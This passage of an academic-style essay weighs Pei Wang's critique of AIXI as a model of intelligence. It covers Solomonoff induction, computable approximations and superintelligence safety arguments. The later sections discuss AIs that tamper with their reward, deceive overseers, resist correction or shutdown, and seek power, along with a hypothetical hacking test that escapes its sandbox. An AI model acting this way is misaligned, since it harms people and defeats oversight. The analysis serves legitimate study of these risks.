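Solomonoff's method gives the next bit a probability of 5/7, or 71%, of being a 1. A computer that stops after one second has only the first program and calculates 100%. After two seconds it gives 33%, which is further from the right answer and favours 0 over 1. It reaches 71% only after an hour.

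Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains that this difficulty is general. A computable procedure can produce answers that converge on Solomonoff's predictions, but nobody can be sure that the next answer will be more accurate than the last. A user who needs a prediction has to stop the procedure at some point, and the theory does not specify when.

Sterkenburg also uses an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can construct an endless sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor rates less likely, or either bit if it rates them equally. A program can produce this sequence because it can run the predictor. Yet the predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above 50%. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable pattern, which is the ability that was supposed to make Solomonoff's method the ideal.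 A larger approximation may learn some patterns that a smaller one misses, but it will always miss others.

Defenders of the ideal can reply that approximations get closer to it as the limits on them go to infinity. Sterkenburg grants this but doubts that it gives researchers any guidance. With a suitable choice of universal machine and limits, any computable method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, so the advice to approximate it rules out no computable method. He thinks researchers would do better to ask which assumptions their learning methods make and where those assumptions hold.

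He also reports the philosopher Neth's dilemma for defenders of Solomonoff's method. To the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary, they reply that different versions of the method will almost surely agree in the end. They point to computable approximations when critics object that nobody can compute the method. They cannot give both answers, because two approximations may go on disagreeing forever.

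These arguments support Wang's conclusion that the ideal gives engineers little direction, but only the argument about stopping early depends on limited time. Putnam's argument applies to every program, including NARS, however much time and memory it has. It is a weaker objection to NARS because Wang never claimed that NARS would find every pattern. It also doesn't show whether NARS learns more useful patterns than an approximation of AIXI.

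### AIXItl and the Monte Carlo approximation

According to a post in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a set of unsigned mailing-list messages on Hutter's website, his bounded variant of AIXI, called AIXItl, is guaranteed to do as well as any program within its length limit, apart from constant factors. Those factors include the time needed to try every other program first. A limit of 100 bits allows about 10^30 programs, and a computer a billion times faster would raise the limit by only about 30 bits. Another message estimates that the problem is tractable enough in practice for human-level AI on silicon, but the excerpt contains no supporting calculation. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) himself calls AIXItl "still computationally intractable". AIXItl's intractability is good evidence for Wang's view that merely adding limits to AIXI does not produce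 a usable design.

Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, changed much more and presented the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI. For planning, their program uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures and samples promising actions more often. For prediction, it replaces the set of all programs with context tree weighting, a data compression method that combines many simple models that each predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits.

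At the lowest level, these models estimate probabilities by counting outcomes, much as NARS does. After three successes in four trials, context tree weighting normally estimates the probability of another success as (3 + 1/2) / (4 + 1) = 0.7, which equals Wang's expectation with k = 1. The two designs differ in how they choose what to count and how they combine the results.

The program learned noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a simplified form of poker) and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. The same agent played every game. Hutter's learning curves also include two mazes, a biased version of rock-paper-scissors, and "Tiger", in which the agent must work out from unreliable sounds which door hides a tiger. The curves cover up to a million cycles of experience. Hutter wrote that this success was "finally muting earlier critique that UAI is only a theory".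 UAI, or universal artificial intelligence, is his name for the theory behind AIXI.

He was right that the theory had led to a working program, and this counts against any claim that AIXI is useless to engineers. It is weaker evidence that real systems approach AIXI. Hutter's curves show reward rising with experience, not performance approaching AIXI's as computing power grows. With more planning time, the program's choices converge on the best plan under its own limited set of models. It will never detect a pattern that depends on bits further back than those models cover, unless a programmer extends their range. As Wang said could happen, this working system does not converge on AIXI simply by running for longer.

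How far the program refutes Wang's broader thesis depends on what counts as a minor revision of AIXI. Veness and colleagues kept AIXI's overall structure, which combines a weighted mixture of models with a search for the highest expected reward, but replaced the contents of both parts. The program is finite and can stop sampling whenever it needs to act. But it still has a fixed list of actions and a single reward to maximize, and it does not have to divide its time among competing tasks as NARS does. It therefore shows that an idealised theory can inspire a practical learner, which Wang's thesis allows, but not that such a learner meets the requirements of AIKR.

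### Later extensions

*A Direct Approximation of AIXI Using Logical State Abstractions* (2022) extends this line of work by adapting context tree weighting to logical descriptions of the agent's situation, which makes it easier for designers to supply background knowledge. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it moves away from AIXI's ideal of starting without bias towards particular environments. It is closer to Sterkenburg's advice to choose a method's assumptions deliberately.

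A more theoretical extension concerns agents that learn about one another, which Hutter ranked in 2009 as the most important of his open problems. AIXI assumes that its environment is computable, but an environment that contains a second AIXI is not, so neither agent's hypotheses include the other. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a framework for learning with several agents and extends results about Solomonoff's mixture of programs to embedded agents, which are part of the world they predict. This removes the idealisation that an agent stands outside its environment, but not the idealisation of unlimited resources that Wang objects to. No computer can calculate a Solomonoff mixture exactly, and a designer still has to decide how an agent should use its limited time.

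## What the critique means for arguments about superintelligence

Researchers also use AIXI as a model of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They ask what such a system would try to do, which doesn't require building or approximating AIXI. If AIXI is a bad model of intelligence, as Wang says, some of their answers may not apply to any machine that people build.

### Safety arguments that rest on AIXI

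In *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, an annotated list of his publications, Hutter calls AIXI and its variants "ideally suited" to studying the safety of superintelligence with mathematical rigor. Much of this work concerns AIXI's reward. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes programmers who press a button to reward AIXI whenever it does something they like. AIXI would try to take control of the button, because that brings more reward than working out what the programmers want. Researchers call this wireheading, by analogy with rats that kept pressing a lever to stimulate their own brains and neglected to eat.

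According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hutter's 2005 book discussed the possibility that AIXI would manipulate or threaten the people who supply its rewards. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) adds that keeping control of the reward could plausibly require control of all existing infrastructure. Hutter has conjectured that a wireheading agent would still protect itself and acquire resources. A comment in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, a forum page with a transcript of one of his talks, reports that he invited PhD students to prove or disprove the conjecture.

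Some of the results are reassuring. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Everitt, Filan, Hutter and colleagues, asks whether an agent that could rewrite its own goals would do so. Its example is a chess program that can replace the goal of winning with a goal that counts every outcome as perfect. Suppose the program would win six of its next ten games with its present goal but only one with the new goal, because it would no longer care which moves it made. Whether it changes its goal depends on how it evaluates the future.

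| Type of agent | How it evaluates the change | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By the goal it will have afterwards | 6 | 10 | Rewrites |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, assuming that its play will not change | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that its play will get worse | 6 | 1 | Keeps the goal |

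The numbers only illustrate the three results, which Everitt and colleagues prove in general. The proof for realistic agents does not rule out wireheading, since a realistic chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports its wins. The agent would also resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goal and later tried to correct it.

These proofs assume an agent that chooses optimally. Everitt and colleagues defend the assumption by saying that "perfect rationality may be viewed as a limit point for increasing intelligence", which is close to the claim about convergence that Wang rejects. His objection weakens the reassuring result most, because a realistic agent with too little time to think could misjudge a change to its own code and lose its goal by accident. The warning about wireheading depends less on optimal choice, since a limited agent needs to notice only one way of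 tampering with its reward.

The warning depends on the agent's design. *Embedded Agency* reports that the problem disappears for agents that use their own utility function to evaluate expected observations instead of maximizing a reward signal, although errors in recognizing objects could bring it back. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) propose an agent that treats the reward as evidence about what it should value, with a constraint on its actions that removes the incentive to tamper.

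### Wang's inference and Muehlhauser's reply

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He wanted the field to speed up safety research and slow down capabilities research. He and Wang debated this proposal by email in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (2012).

Wang argued that AIXI is not intelligent because it does not obey AIKR, and that most of Muehlhauser's conclusions were about systems of that type and so fail. His definition of intelligence cannot support this inference alone, because a machine can be dangerous whether or not Wang calls it intelligent. He also needs the factual claim that nobody will build a machine similar enough to AIXI for the conclusions to apply. He did claim that the kind of AGI Muehlhauser had in mind would never be built.

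Muehlhauser replied that he had a broader kind of intelligence in mind, the capacity to use resources efficiently to achieve one's preferences, which a system can have with or without AIKR. He then asked whether Wang thought humans were already close to a natural ceiling on this capacity. Wang did not answer in his next message, although this question matters more to arguments about superintelligence than whether AIXI counts as intelligent.

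Wang reasonably objected that a broad definition of intelligence may cover systems so different that nothing interesting is true of them all. AIXI and NARS could both satisfy Muehlhauser's definition and still behave differently, so Muehlhauser needs separate reasons to expect danger from systems with limited resources.

*Exploratory Engineering in AI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2014) concedes that nobody can compute the original AIXI, but says that the results about wireheading do not depend on infinite computation and also hold for finite variants. This answers only part of Wang's objection. He objects to assuming that a machine has sufficient resources for its tasks, and a finite machine may still have them.

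*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar argument without AIXI. An AI that earns rewards by satisfying requests might realize it could get far more by overwriting the memory where its reward is stored. People would probably try to stop it, so it would have reason to preserve itself and to deceive them until it was safe from interference. The AI only has to compare two plans, which a system under AIKR could do. But the argument depends on the AI wanting the reward itself. A system that had only learned to like the activities that earned rewards in training would have no motive to overwrite that memory.

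### Instrumental convergence without AIXI

Muehlhauser's main argument was instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. He said it would hold for a very broad range of agents with a roughly human capacity to adapt under AIKR, and referred Wang to a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Wang could not access the paper and guessed that Bostrom had made additional assumptions.

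In one respect, AIKR makes the thesis more plausible. AIXI has no use for a faster computer, because its computing power is already unlimited. A system under AIKR may at any time receive tasks that exceed its capacity, so it would nearly always benefit from more processors, memory and information. Insufficient knowledge may have a similar effect. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) analyses Self-AIXI, a variant of AIXI that relies more on learning, and finds that power-seeking can arise from a drive to reduce uncertainty and keep options open, as well as from the usefulness of power for other goals. The formal result is about an idealised agent, but a system with insufficient knowledge also has reason to explore.

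However, not all agents try to preserve themselves. In the talk transcribed in *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, Hutter describes agents whose rewards are always negative. If shutdown counts as zero and ten more cycles would bring −0.2 each, the agent prefers shutdown because continuing would bring a total of −2.

Showing that an agent would want more resources also falls well short of showing that it would take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve their goals, that they would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe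 needs the third and strongest claim, and Thorstad thinks the leading defenses of that claim fail to establish it.

One of these defenses, a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, does not use AIXI. In a simplified case, an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is shutdown, and each state has a different value. Shutdown has the highest value in only a quarter of the possible ways to assign the four values to the states, so most assignments favour staying on. The theorem's model has a finite number of states, but it assumes that the agent chooses optimally, so it too leaves out AIKR.

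Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, so shuffled versions of those values are little help in predicting what it will do. He also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which an agent might count sheep forever. The same counting method would then imply that most agents choose Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as equivalent to shutdown, the number of states was never a good guide to its behaviour.

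These objections are better than Wang's because they apply no matter how much computing power an agent has. They weaken the argument that an agent would cause a catastrophe because resources are useful to it, but they do not show that advanced systems will have values that restrain them.

### Do goals drift or protect themselves?

Wang also doubted that an AGI would keep the goals its designers gave it, and thought it wrong to assume that those goals would always dominate its decisions. An adaptive system derives new goals from its old ones, using beliefs that may be wrong or incomplete. For example, a system whose goal is to keep a shop supplied may derive the goal of keeping a delivery van running. If the system lacks the time to trace each goal back to its origin, it may go on maintaining the van after the shop has closed.

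Muehlhauser agreed that such instrumental goals would change, but argued that an advanced AGI would protect its *final* goals. He quoted Bostrom's argument that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future. Everitt and colleagues later showed that this reasoning works only for an agent that foresees the effects of changing itself and judges them by its present goals. Their proof does not cover NARS, which has no single function for evaluating its whole future. Muehlhauser's claim is therefore too strong if applied to all advanced systems. Wang also goes too far when he says that an AGI's goals will necessarily keep changing, because a system could adapt its methods and keep its main goal, even if nobody could guarantee that it would.

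Muehlhauser added that people can often predict where a capable system will end up without predicting each step. If a superintelligence's only final goal were to finish *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, it would very probably succeed. The example is convincing because it assumes one fixed goal and plenty of knowledge and resources, but Wang denies that an AGI would have any of these.

Drifting goals are not necessarily safer than fixed ones. A derived goal can create the same need for resources as an original one, and drift could weaken a goal that had limited the system's behaviour. But a system with several competing goals may be less likely to sacrifice everything for one of them, as in Thorstad's bank example.

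### Does the lack of a guarantee support caution?

Wang concluded that under AIKR, nobody can build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, because people disagree about which goals it should have, designers cannot fully control its experience, and even a system with good goals can cause damage through ignorance in a new situation. He compared the problem to raising children, since nobody can require parents to have only babies who will never become criminals. In his view, safety would depend mainly on education, and researchers would have to learn how to educate AGIs by interacting with early ones.

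One reader of Muehlhauser and Wang's exchange commented that if building an AGI is like raising a child, but with a much less certain outcome, it sounds like a bad thing to attempt. The reader thought this was a reason to stop funding capabilities research. Another reader answered that most children grow up to be average people. A third asked how dangerous an average person would be with far more than human power.

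The lack of a safety guarantee is not enough to reject Wang's plan, because engineers cannot guarantee the safety of a bridge either. The plan's merit depends on whether people can recover from early mistakes. It is reasonable if the first AGIs can do only limited damage, since researchers can then correct them and learn from the failures. If an early failure could be irreversible, Wang's argument strengthens the case for caution, because it implies that no one can prove a design safe in advance.

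Wang opposed slowing down research because he thought nobody had enough evidence to ask for it. He also said banning research because of imaginary risks does as much harm as risky research. AIKR does not support this position, because people deciding about AI also have insufficient knowledge and have to weigh the harm of acting too early against the harm of acting too late.

### Skill and the rate at which it grows

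Wang distinguishes a system's skill, S(t), from the rate at which it grows, S′(t), and this gives him another reason to set superintelligence aside. A typical machine-learning system improves during training and then levels off, so S′(t) falls towards zero. NARS is supposed to keep learning at a roughly constant rate. In a superintelligence, both S(t) and S′(t) would keep rising. Wang regards this as a purely theoretical possibility, because nobody has said what such a system would be like, except that it would be superhuman and incomprehensible.

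However, a rising rate can be comprehensible. A student who learns to read, for example, can then learn other subjects faster. Wang allows that a system's intelligence may change during its lifetime, though much less than its skills do. He has good reason to ask what mechanism would keep the rate rising, but he does not show that no such mechanism can exist.

Even a constant rate of learning can lead to superhuman skill. Suppose the best human expert scores 100 on some scale, and a system starts at 40 and gains 10 points a year. It matches the expert after six years and reaches 200 after sixteen. Wang would need a limit on S(t), the system's skill at time t, to rule this out, and he does not give one.

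Risk also does not depend only on what Wang calls intelligence. The harm a system can do depends mainly on its skill and what it has access to. Muehlhauser and Hibbard describe how automated trading programs lost Knight Capital $440 million in one day in 2012. A program can cause such a loss without continuing to learn, as long as people give it enough authority. A system's rate of learning affects how long people can rely on what they know about it, because a system that changes after its developers test it may no longer behave as it did in the tests.

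### Evidence from current systems

Wang's *Will ChatGPT and its successors be Artificial General Intelligence?*, written after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, argues that ChatGPT summarizes people's solutions instead of solving problems, and is "probably not useful for finding solutions to problems beyond the current human consensus". *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning* (Wang, 2025) is more careful about performance, and says that language models can solve many reasoning problems without having a reasoning mechanism. People can teach a model a rule of inference, but Wang thinks the model stores it as another learned statement, whereas NARS has such rules built in.

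A system built on language models has since gone beyond that consensus. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind program in which language models propose changes to code and an automatic test keeps the versions that score best. In 11 dimensions, the program found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere of the same size, one more than the previous record. Wang could reply that the result depends partly on the test, but a system that could only summarize people's solutions would not have improved on them.

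This result shows that a system can improve on the best previous work in a demanding field without AIXI's unlimited computation. It does not show that the system reasons in Wang's sense or learns at an increasing rate. But the arrangement is valid whatever process produced it, so we cannot use the lack of a "reasoning mechanism" to predict what such systems will be unable to do.

AlphaEvolve also contributed to AI research. Novikov and colleagues report that it sped up a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which shortened the training by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it helped improve the process that produces its own components.

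This is evidence that AI can speed up AI research, but not that one system is raising its own S′(t). People chose the task, and faster training does not by itself produce a model that learns better. Even if AI did half of *all* research work instantly, research would only go twice as fast, as long as the amount of human work stayed the same. Still, progress could accelerate without any single system of the kind Wang dismisses. A company could use each generation of models to develop the next one faster, even if every model stopped learning at release.

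A system could also cause harm without speeding up research. Suppose developers test how well an AI can break into computers. They tell it that its targets are simulated, but a configuration error has connected it to the internet. The AI could break into real companies' computers while doing only what the developers asked.

This hypothetical case fits Wang's warning that a system can cause damage through ignorance in a new situation. The AI would need enough skill and access to do the damage, but it would not need a desire for power or unlimited computation. The reason for caution therefore does not depend on AIXI.
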